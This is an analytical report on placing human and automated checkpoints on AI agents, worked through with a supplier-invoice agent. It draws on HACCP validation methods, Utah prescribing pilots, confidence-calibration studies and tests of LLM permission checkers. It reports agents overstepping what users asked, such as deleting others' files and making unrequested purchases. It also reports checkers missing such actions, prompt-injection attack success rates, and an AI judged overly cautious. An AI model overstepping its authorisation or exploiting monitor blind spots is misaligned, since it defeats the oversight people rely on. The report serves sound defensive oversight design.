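Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before anything runs, a researcher must approve a plan that lists the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method, and the maximum number of times it may inject a sample into the instrument. After that, software checks each submission against the approved plan, and the researcher doesn't have to approve again.

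Magentic-UI also shows users its plan before acting, and seven of the 12 participants in the user study edited it, usually to add their own preferences. But its plans are written in ordinary sentences, and the agent often did more in a step than the sentence described. The laboratory plan is safer because it contains limits that a program can check.

*HAS-Bench* (2026), which evaluates how agents work with people, scores each request for approval from 0 to 2. A good request is timely and concerns something high-stakes, ambiguous, protected or covered by a policy. Asking again within a scope the user has already confirmed counts as over-asking. This rule suits the laboratory agent, whose scope is exact. A second question might be worth the interruption if the user had approved something less exact, such as "pay this month's invoices".

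### Official guidance and law

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under Principle 10, on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, since they can't approve every action in a long task. These points depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can also monitor the agent as it works, review actions in batches, or have AI systems help with oversight.

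Under Principle 10, developers should relax approval requirements only when an agent has proven reliable. But a good record can mislead them if the approvals themselves prevented the harm. The company that phoned suppliers for five years without paying a criminal would have made this mistake if it had stopped calling because of that record.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in its governance framework for agentic AI. It asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Outlier behaviour is a useful addition, since someone should probably look at a €60,000 invoice from a supplier that normally bills €2,000, even if it matches an order.

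Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. It requires that the people overseeing a system have certain abilities, such as being able to disregard or override its output, and lets the organisation choose which steps to oversee. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). It delayed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

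FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. It gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples of standalone high-risk systems. An agent that pays suppliers probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the company would still have to choose its own checkpoints after 2027.

### Three rules on the invoice agent

Suppose the company tries three of these rules on its 10,000 monthly invoices. Under the first, the agent asks before every irreversible action. Under the second, it asks when it is less than 90% sure about an invoice (2% of invoices) or when the amount is over €10,000 (another 5%). Under the third, a clerk approves one payment plan each working day. The last row shows the placement from the HACCP decision tree, which puts a phone call at step 4, before a new account takes effect, and an automatic program at step 6.

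| Rule | Where someone has to act | Human work each month | Does it stop a forged bank account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before irreversible actions | Steps 6 and 7 | 20,000 approvals | Rarely, because the payment agrees with the altered record |
| Ask if confidence is low or cost is high | Mostly steps 2, 3 and 6 | 700 approvals | Only by luck |
| Approve a daily plan | Before step 1 | About 20 approvals | Only if the plan limits payments to verified accounts |
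| HACCP decision tree | Step 4, and step 6 when the program stops a payment | 100 phone calls and about 100 false alarms | Usually, because someone calls the number already on file |

At one minute each, 20,000 approvals take 333 hours, or full-time work for two people. The phone calls take about 17 hours and the false alarms about 50.

The irreversibility rule and the decision tree both place a checkpoint at the release of the payment and none at the first three steps, where the agent only reads and decides. But the irreversibility rule requires only that a person approve the payment, not that they compare the account with a verified list or look for a delivery record. About one payment in 20,000 would go to a criminal, and a person who sees only the invoice, the order and the supplier record couldn't distinguish it from the others.

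They differ on step 4. Changing the bank account number is reversible, since anyone can type the old one back in, so the agent doesn't ask for approval. Two steps later, it sends money to the new account, and the bank may not be able to get it back. The instructions in *SteerBench-Work* could lead to the same mistake, because the update is internal and free, and the agent has the forged email as current evidence for it.

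A better test of reversibility would be whether someone is likely to notice the mistake while they can still undo it. The change at step 4 fails this test because the payment may follow within minutes. The company could also adopt the broader rule in Pegasus AI Studio and ask for approval before any change of state. This would cover step 4, but it could produce 40,000 prompts a month if every invoice went through all four acting steps. The prompt alone also wouldn't expose a forged email.

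The opposite problem occurs at step 7. Nobody can unsend a confirmation email, so the irreversibility rule requires 10,000 approvals. But if the company restricts the email to a fixed template and the supplier's registered contact, a reviewer has almost nothing to catch. A rule that is also based on the consequence, as in *CASEL*, would probably not require approval for these emails.

The clerk approves the daily plan before the agent opens that day's mail, so a forged email can't change what the clerk approved. But new account numbers also arrive in the mail. A plan that allows payments to "the account on the invoice" would let the criminal's account through, while one that allows only accounts on a verified list would stop it. When limited to verified accounts, the plan works much like the program at step 6.

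### The case for the simpler rules

The comparison favours the decision tree partly because its questions were applied to hazards the team already knew about. A real team starts with an empty worksheet, may need several long meetings to fill it in, and will miss some hazards. In contrast, one developer could label the invoice agent's four acting tools in an afternoon.

The simpler rules can also cover actions nobody foresaw. Suppose someone connects the invoice agent to a new tool that cancels purchase orders. Under deny, allow, then ask, the first cancellation goes to a person, because the tool is on neither list. The HACCP plan doesn't cover cancellations until the team updates it. This advantage depends on asking by default, because software that allowed every action it didn't recognise as dangerous could let the cancellation through.

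The case is stronger for general-purpose agents because they have no fixed workflow to draw. A coding agent, for example, may repair a website in the morning and move a database in the afternoon. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with narrow tasks because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

However, actions that everyone foresaw can still cause harm. The calendar agent read events and emailed colleagues. A developer could reasonably have put both actions on the allow list, and the email would still have revealed the medical appointment.

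A hazard study can be small. During interviews of about an hour with Lee and colleagues, each developer diagrammed one risk's causes, its consequences, and the controls for both. Such a diagram won't be complete, but a company could make one for each of its few most damaging actions.

The company could start the invoice agent with deny, allow and ask rules, then replace the general approval prompts with specific checks as the team works through the worksheet. The agent should still ask for approval of any action that neither the rules nor the worksheet covers. The team can review those prompts each month, since each one may need a new row in the worksheet.

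## Critical limits and proof that a checkpoint works

At a critical control point, the team decides beforehand what is good enough by setting a critical limit, whereas an approval prompt leaves the reviewer to decide case by case. Under Codex Alimentarius, the limit must be something people can measure or observe, the readings must come soon enough to hold back the affected food, and the business needs evidence that meeting the limit controls the hazard. Teams can easily find numbers for an agent that meet the first two requirements, but it is much harder to show that keeping to those numbers controls the hazard.

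### Why juice makers measure temperature

The US juice HACCP rule, which the FDA issued in 2001, requires processors to achieve a 5-log reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice. One log is a factor of ten, so a 5-log reduction leaves one microbe in 100,000.

Counting microbes is a poor way to check that juice has been heated enough. Suppose untreated juice contains 1,000 bacteria per litre. A 5-log treatment leaves about one per 100 litres, so a laboratory that tests one litre finds nothing 99% of the time. If weak heating leaves ten times as many, the laboratory still finds nothing 90% of the time. A thermometer gives an immediate reading, covers all the juice flowing past it, and can show the temperature drifting down before it reaches the limit.

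But a thermometer doesn't detect bacteria. Its readings are useful only because microbiologists have worked out how heat kills them. At a constant temperature, each second of heating kills roughly the same share of the bacteria that are still alive. If *D* is the time it takes to kill 90% of them, and *t* is the heating time, then

log reduction = *t* ÷ *D*

If *D* is 1.2 seconds at some temperature, a 5-log reduction takes six seconds. *D* is longer at lower temperatures, so the critical limit has to include both a temperature and a time.

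Laboratories measure *D* by heating samples that contain millions of bacteria and counting the survivors at intervals. This is validation, and a juice maker doesn't have to repeat it. Codex Alimentarius lets businesses rely on published research, regulations or an equipment maker's tests, as long as these fit their own product and process. One of its examples is a manufacturer's study of the time, temperature and bed depth needed to roast nuts. A company that piled the nuts twice as deep could meet the time and temperature limits and still not know whether the nuts in the middle got hot enough.

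A precise measurement can also measure the wrong thing. *Evaluation of an alkaline hydrolysis method under atmospheric pressure* (Allende, Bortolaia et al., 2025) reviews a proposal to the European Food Safety Authority for dissolving dead pets in hot alkali. The approved method heats the remains to at least 150 °C under pressure, but the applicant wanted to use 95.5 °C for at least 14 hours. The applicant had to show a 6-log reduction in the infectivity of prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, because they were the hardest hazard to destroy. It used mass spectrometry to show that no protein fragments above a certain size remained. The reviewers did not accept this as proof, because the absence of large fragments did not show how far infectivity had fallen.

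### Three kinds of limit for an agent

A company might use exact conditions, scores or human judgements as limits for an agent. The table lists several examples and whether meeting each limit shows that the hazard is under control.

| Kind | Limit for the invoice agent | Does meeting it control the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact condition | The account is on the verified list | Yes, for a planted account, if the list is right |
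| Exact condition | The account matches the supplier record | No, because a forged email may have changed the record |
| Exact condition | The amount is no more than what remains on the order | Only for large errors |
| Score | The agent is at least 90% confident | Unknown until the company tests it on similar invoices |
| Score | A judge model, meaning a second model that grades the work, gives at least 8 out of 10 | Unknown, for the same reason |
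| Human judgement | A clerk thinks the payment looks right | Unknown until the company tests the clerk |
| Human judgement | A clerk calls the number on file, and the supplier reads out the same account number | Yes, unless a criminal has changed the number on file |

Exact conditions are the closest to a temperature limit, because a program can test them on every payment and will give the same answer each time. The first two rows are equally exact, but only the first protects against a forged email. Like the missing protein fragments, the second can be measured accurately but doesn't settle the question.

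The third row is a compromise. If the agent misreads an invoice for €4,000 as €4,900, and the order is for €10,000, the payment passes. A rule that the amount must equal the order would stop this payment, but also every legitimate invoice for part of an order. The company could instead compare the amount with the value of the goods in the delivery record.

Human judgement can be a valid limit if the person records an observation, not just an opinion. Codex Alimentarius accepts observable limits such as a pump setting. In the last row, the clerk has to hear the supplier read out the account number, because a supplier who hears the clerk read it and is asked to confirm it may say yes without looking at it.

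### How far to trust an agent's confidence

Confidence is an attractive measure because an agent can state it at every step for almost no money. Two 2026 studies compared agents' stated confidence with how often they succeeded.

| Study and setting | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
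| Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| *Last Step Matters*, halfway through the task | 77% | 31% |
| *Last Step Matters*, at the end of the task | 65% | 31% |

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then read the finished code and, without being able to run the tests, estimated the chance that it was correct. A checkpoint that accepted all code with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failures. Telling the second agent to look for bugs first reduced that share to 45% but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that found overconfidence in every model it tested.

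*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a calibration error of 46 percentage points halfway through long tasks and 34 at the end. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success among cases with similar confidence. Waiting until the end reduces the error somewhat, but by then an invoice agent has released the payment. Kaddour and colleagues found no such benefit. Estimates made before the work started separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance.

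A company could correct for overconfidence by looking up how often the agent succeeds when it says 90%. Kaddour and colleagues did something similar for GPT-5.2 Codex and reduced its calibration error from 42 percentage points to one. But to help a company decide which code to check, the scores also have to be lower for failures than for successes. An agent that answered "35%" for every one of these tasks would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher score only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is a little more positive, finding that confidence is useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability until someone recalibrates it.

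Training can make an agent's confidence scores more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched whether its whole attempt later succeeded. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A company could use such a score to send whole categories of invoice to a clerk at the start, but the score would be less useful for finding the one invoice that went wrong.

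These tasks were much harder than reading an invoice, and newer models have replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. An agent that handles 99% of invoices correctly can't be overconfident by 40 points on average. But the company still needs the agent to give low confidence scores to the 1% it gets wrong, and a forged email gives it little reason to do so.

A score can therefore serve as a critical limit only after the company has measured how many faults get past it. After that, a score of "90%" doesn't have to mean a true 90%, just as the number on a pump's dial doesn't have to mean anything outside the factory.

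### Testing a checkpoint with seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that someone inserts to test whether a checkpoint catches it. To test the phone call at step 4, a security colleague could send the agent forged notices in the names of real suppliers who have agreed to help. The notices would ask for payment into an account the company owns, so the company wouldn't lose money if one got through. The colleague would count how many notices got past the call and then restore the supplier records.

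The statistics are the same as for sampling food. If the checkpoint's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all *n* seeded faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

Bounding the miss rate with 95% confidence means that if the true miss rate were higher than the bound, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time.

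| Seeded faults, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, a 5-log reduction |

A single miss in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three misses raise it to 2.6%.

Microbiologists can show a 5-log reduction from heating in an afternoon because one tube may hold ten million bacteria. If 100 survive, the reduction is 5 logs. An office has to seed its faults one by one. At ten minutes each, 300,000 phone calls would take one person about 25 years. A program that compares account numbers could check 300,000 invented payments quickly, but the payments would have to vary. If every one had a wrong digit, the test wouldn't show how the program handles an account number that contains a space.

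The company doesn't need a 5-log reduction, which would mean one payment to a criminal every 17,000 years. In the earlier example, calls that missed 5% of the six or so false accounts a year would let one through about every three years. If that is acceptable, 59 seeded notices are enough, which is about ten hours of calls. The company should work out the miss rate it needs before it tests, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets.

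The test should also include genuine account changes, because a clerk who rejected every change would catch all 59 forgeries but also stop honest suppliers from being paid.

### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

A clean result applies only to faults like the ones in the test. Under the European rules that Allende and colleagues applied, a company that tests a treatment on a harmless microbe already in the material must use one that is at least as hard to kill as the dangerous one, but not much harder. The pet company had also submitted studies in which bacterial spores died well before the end of the treatment, but these gave little evidence about prions, which are tougher.

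Forged emails full of spelling mistakes are too easy to catch, so a weak checkpoint could pass a test that uses them. But if the seeded faults are far too hard to catch, the company might give up a check that works well against ordinary criminals.

Microbiologists can compare the resistance of two organisms in a laboratory, but a company can't do this with forgeries because it has seen only the ones it caught, and those it missed were probably better. It can make its test forgeries more realistic by copying ones that fooled other companies, or by taking a genuine notice and changing only the account number. It could also hire outsiders who don't know how the check works to write them.

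The company should count results separately for each type of fault. If 300 seeded faults consist of 50 each of six types, a perfect score bounds the miss rate for each type at 5.8%, not 1%. The 1% bound applies to the average miss rate across that mixture, and real criminals may prefer the type that the checkpoint handles worst.

People may also be more careful when they know they are being tested. The seeded notices should therefore arrive unannounced and at a believable rate, perhaps five a month for a year instead of 59 in one week. The company would then wait a year for its answer, so it may want a quick test before launch and a slower one afterwards. Codex Alimentarius similarly calls for evidence, as production begins, that control is consistent in practice.

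### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing medical AI with oversight that loosens in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

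If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. An AI that got one prescription in 100 wrong would make no errors in the first 100 37% of the time. If the next 500 also had no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for all 600 would be 0.5%, but those 500 patients would have received their prescriptions before anyone checked them.

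These bounds assume that the physicians notice every error. If they noticed only three in four, finding no errors in the first stage would be consistent with an error rate of almost 4%. The physicians may also disagree with the AI when it hasn't made an error. Nolla Health says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, so a few disagreements in the first 100 would be normal. Someone has to decide which of them count as errors.

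Two other Utah pilots, both for renewing existing prescriptions, show why that decision should come first. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), physicians review renewals by Doctronic's AI for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5% to 10% each month. The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials say the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first phase before moving to the second, but this is an intention rather than a critical limit because it has no number attached.

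Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the rest, which brought the share of renewals that at least one physician found appropriate to 97%. The agreement doesn't settle whether either figure is good enough. A separate summary from the Utah Department of Commerce gives pass marks for an AI from another company, Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines. Physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's AI would miss the first mark on either figure, though the two programmes cover different drugs.

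Legion's limits are clear, but meeting them proves less than it seems to. An AI could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 and still have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. Human judgement is also an uncertain standard. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* say that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but it means the agreement rate can't distinguish a very good AI from a perfect one. The severity of the disagreements is more informative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the ones it had analysed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

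The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. In HACCP terms, the physician's review starts as a control measure and becomes verification. This can be reasonable if other controls act before the patient gets the medicine. Nolla's AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, can't prescribe pills and doesn't treat severe acne.

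But 100 ordinary patients are a weak test of controls against rare hazards. Suppose one of the creams is unsafe in pregnancy and 2% of patients are pregnant. The first stage would then include only about two pregnant patients. The company could learn far more by submitting 59 invented pregnant patients before launch, without risk to anyone.

### How often to look

A checkpoint can stop working after it passes validation. When a business can't monitor continuously, Codex Alimentarius recommends taking readings often enough to limit how much food is in doubt if a reading is bad.

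The program at step 6 compares every payment with the verified list, so it monitors payments continuously. But the program can fail too, or an engineer can turn it off. Food factories guard against the same problem with metal detectors by regularly sending a test piece of metal down the line. If the detector doesn't react, the factory holds everything that has passed through since the last successful test. The company could do the same with a test payment to an account that isn't on the list.

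The agent makes about 500 payments each working day. If the company runs the test once a day and the test fails, up to 500 payments are in doubt. If it runs the test hourly over an eight-hour day, about 63 payments are in doubt. A program can run the test very quickly, so the company might as well run it every few minutes.

Better still, the company could hold the day's payments, run the test after the last one, and send them all to the bank only if the test succeeds. Food companies similarly review their records before they release a product. Some suppliers would wait a few hours longer for their money, but if the program has stopped working, the company finds out before any money leaves. The test catches only faults that last until it is run. If the engineer turned the program off at two o'clock and back on at three, a test at five would find nothing wrong, so the company also needs a log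 of when the program was off.

A supervisor could monitor the phone calls by checking each day that every new account has a record of a call, with the time, the number and the name of the person who answered. Codex Alimentarius says the people who do the monitoring should not also verify it, so someone other than the clerks and their supervisor should run the seeded tests.

### What to do after a bad reading

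When the company writes the corrective actions for an agent, it has to decide what to hold, what to undo, and how far back to look.

| Finding | Hold | Undo | Look back at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is going to an account that isn't on the verified list | That payment, and any others to the same account | Restore the old account in the supplier record | Every payment to that supplier since the record changed |
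| The program lets a seeded payment through | All payments that haven't left | Ask the bank to recall any payment that fails a repeat check | Every payment since the last successful test |
| A new account has no record of a phone call | All payments to that account | Restore the old account until someone makes the call | Other account changes since the last complete set of records |

Held product in a food plant might be safe, and the business can test it, reheat it, use it for something else or destroy it. Most held payments will also turn out to be fine, and the company can run them through the repaired program and release the ones that pass. It has fewer options for payments it has already sent. The longer it takes to recover from a mistake, the more often the company should test.

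Someone must also have the authority to stop the agent. Codex Alimentarius calls for a designated person who understands the monitoring data and can order corrective action. At Kuraray, operators had an alarm but no procedure for when to open the valve. A clerk who sees a seeded payment go through should be able to pause the day's payments without first finding a manager.

Relaxing the limit stops the alarms, but it is not a corrective action. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewing physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a human for clinical reasons, and one of the company's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the company would need to validate the new setting, because the earlier approvals would be evidence about a different system.

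Last, the business should look for the cause, because it may change how far back to look. Suppose the program passed its test at four o'clock but let a seeded payment through at five. If the log shows that an engineer turned the program off at ten to five, only ten minutes of payments are in doubt. If the program has ignored account numbers with a space in them since an update three weeks ago, the four o'clock test missed the fault because its account number had no space, and the business has about 7,500 payments to recheck.

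## How well human reviewers and automated checkers catch errors

A company that hasn't yet run its own seeded-fault tests can use other people's results as a rough guide. In most of these tests, people who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved a large share of the bad ones. Automated checkers did better on some faults and much worse on others, depending mostly on what information they had.

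### People who approve actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

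Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated checker, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look bad. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so a clerk about to release the company's money would probably do better than 13.6%, though it's hard to say by how much. The drop during a session looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

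In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the prompts were for harmless commands. To find out whether users are reading the prompts, someone has to insert a command they ought to refuse, as in the vendor's test. Users do read some of the plans Claude Code proposes, since they reject 39% of them, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

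Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get work done rather than growing trust. Companies should therefore be careful about treating repeated approvals as a reason to give an agent wider permissions.

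### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one requirement in the other two. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

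Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the review caught the defects.

Skill in Python helped reviewers more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. For the invoice agent, this suggests that the clerk who used to pay the invoices would be a better reviewer than someone who is only good with AI.

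A plausible account of the agent's work can make the problem worse, because an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make an error, such as paying a forged invoice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks before irreversible actions. When people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, they got ten of 12 attempts wrong. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

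### Rare faults and time per decision

Two more experiments measured how often people stop good actions as well as bad ones.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file it is about to send. The volunteers used one of four approval screens, ranging from a plain prompt to one that stated the action's consequence.

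In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 decided on every action individually.

| Experiment | Share of cases that were bad | Bad cases caught | Good cases stopped | Typical time per decision |
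|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One per session | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | One task in three | 39% | Not reported | 6 to 11 minutes per task |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 50% | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |
| Yan, every action approved separately | 39% | 60% | 6% | 8 seconds |

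Yan counts some matters of taste as missed faults. For example, most people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it.

None of these experiments had faults nearly as rare as those in the invoice workflow, where about one payment in 20,000 would go to a criminal. Catching such rare faults requires vigilance, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, had the rarest faults and the lowest detection rate, but the tasks were too different to show that rarity was the cause. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

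If the clerk spent 16 seconds on each payment, as people did with the plain prompt, 10,000 payments a month would take about 45 hours. At 33 seconds each, they would take about 92 hours. The slower reviewers caught more, but they also had a better screen, so the extra time alone may not have helped.

### When the volume of work outgrows the reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

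Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company may not be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human review comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved since early 2024.

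Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of all changes at He and colleagues' company. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because the revert rate is an imperfect measure of missed faults. The result therefore does not show that the lost human review had caught little.

People can revert a faulty change only after they notice the fault, and fewer people were now looking. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change, or leave behind code that works but is hard to maintain. Growth in the number of changes can also lower the revert rate. If a company makes 1,000 changes in January, then makes 1,500 in March and undoes 20 of the January changes that month, the revert rate for March is 1.3%, although 2% of January's changes were bad.

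The equivalent for the invoice agent is the share of payments that the company asks its bank to recall. If a criminal receives a supplier's money, the company may not find out until the supplier complains weeks later. The company could therefore stop phoning suppliers and see no change in the recall rate for a month or two. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the company knows how many there are.

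### Models that judge other models' actions

Claude Code's automated checker is a judge model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so that neither the agent's arguments nor planted instructions can influence its decision. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more of the dangerous actions through.

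Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, from a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the checker approved.

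| Test | Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous commands from Anthropic's test of 1,053 people | Claude Code | 11% | Not reported |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Claude Code, earlier version | 17% | Not reported |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Claude Code, earlier version | 5.7% | Not reported |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Claude Code, earlier version | Not reported | 0.4% |
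| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

On the ambiguous requests, the Codex checker blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so its approval was no evidence that an action was permitted. The other two checkers were not clearly better than chance at distinguishing forbidden actions from permitted ones.

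The large gap between Anthropic's results and Yang and colleagues' is probably due to the different kinds of fault involved. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous by itself, but deleting an old file is dangerous only if it belongs to someone else and the user didn't mean to include it. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. No checker could have identified those rules, though a cautious one might have paused for clarification.

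When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, the miss rates on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. False alarms fell to 3% or less. The agents themselves proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

Using a stronger model wasn't a reliable substitute for stating the limits. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134, which the miss rate alone would not have shown.

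Stating the limits did not prevent every miss. In one run, the Codex checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the action seemed reversible or small. The invoice agent's change to a bank account number at step 4 is both reversible and small. Anthropic describes a related error, in which its checker identifies the danger but treats something the user said earlier as permission. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

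Evidence from deployment is more limited. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users mostly chose which mode to work in, and another model graded the harm, so the checker may not account for the whole difference. A company called Trajectory Labs tested attacks that used planted instructions. With the checker on, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Attacks on Codex succeeded more often, at 19% without its checker and 6% with it.

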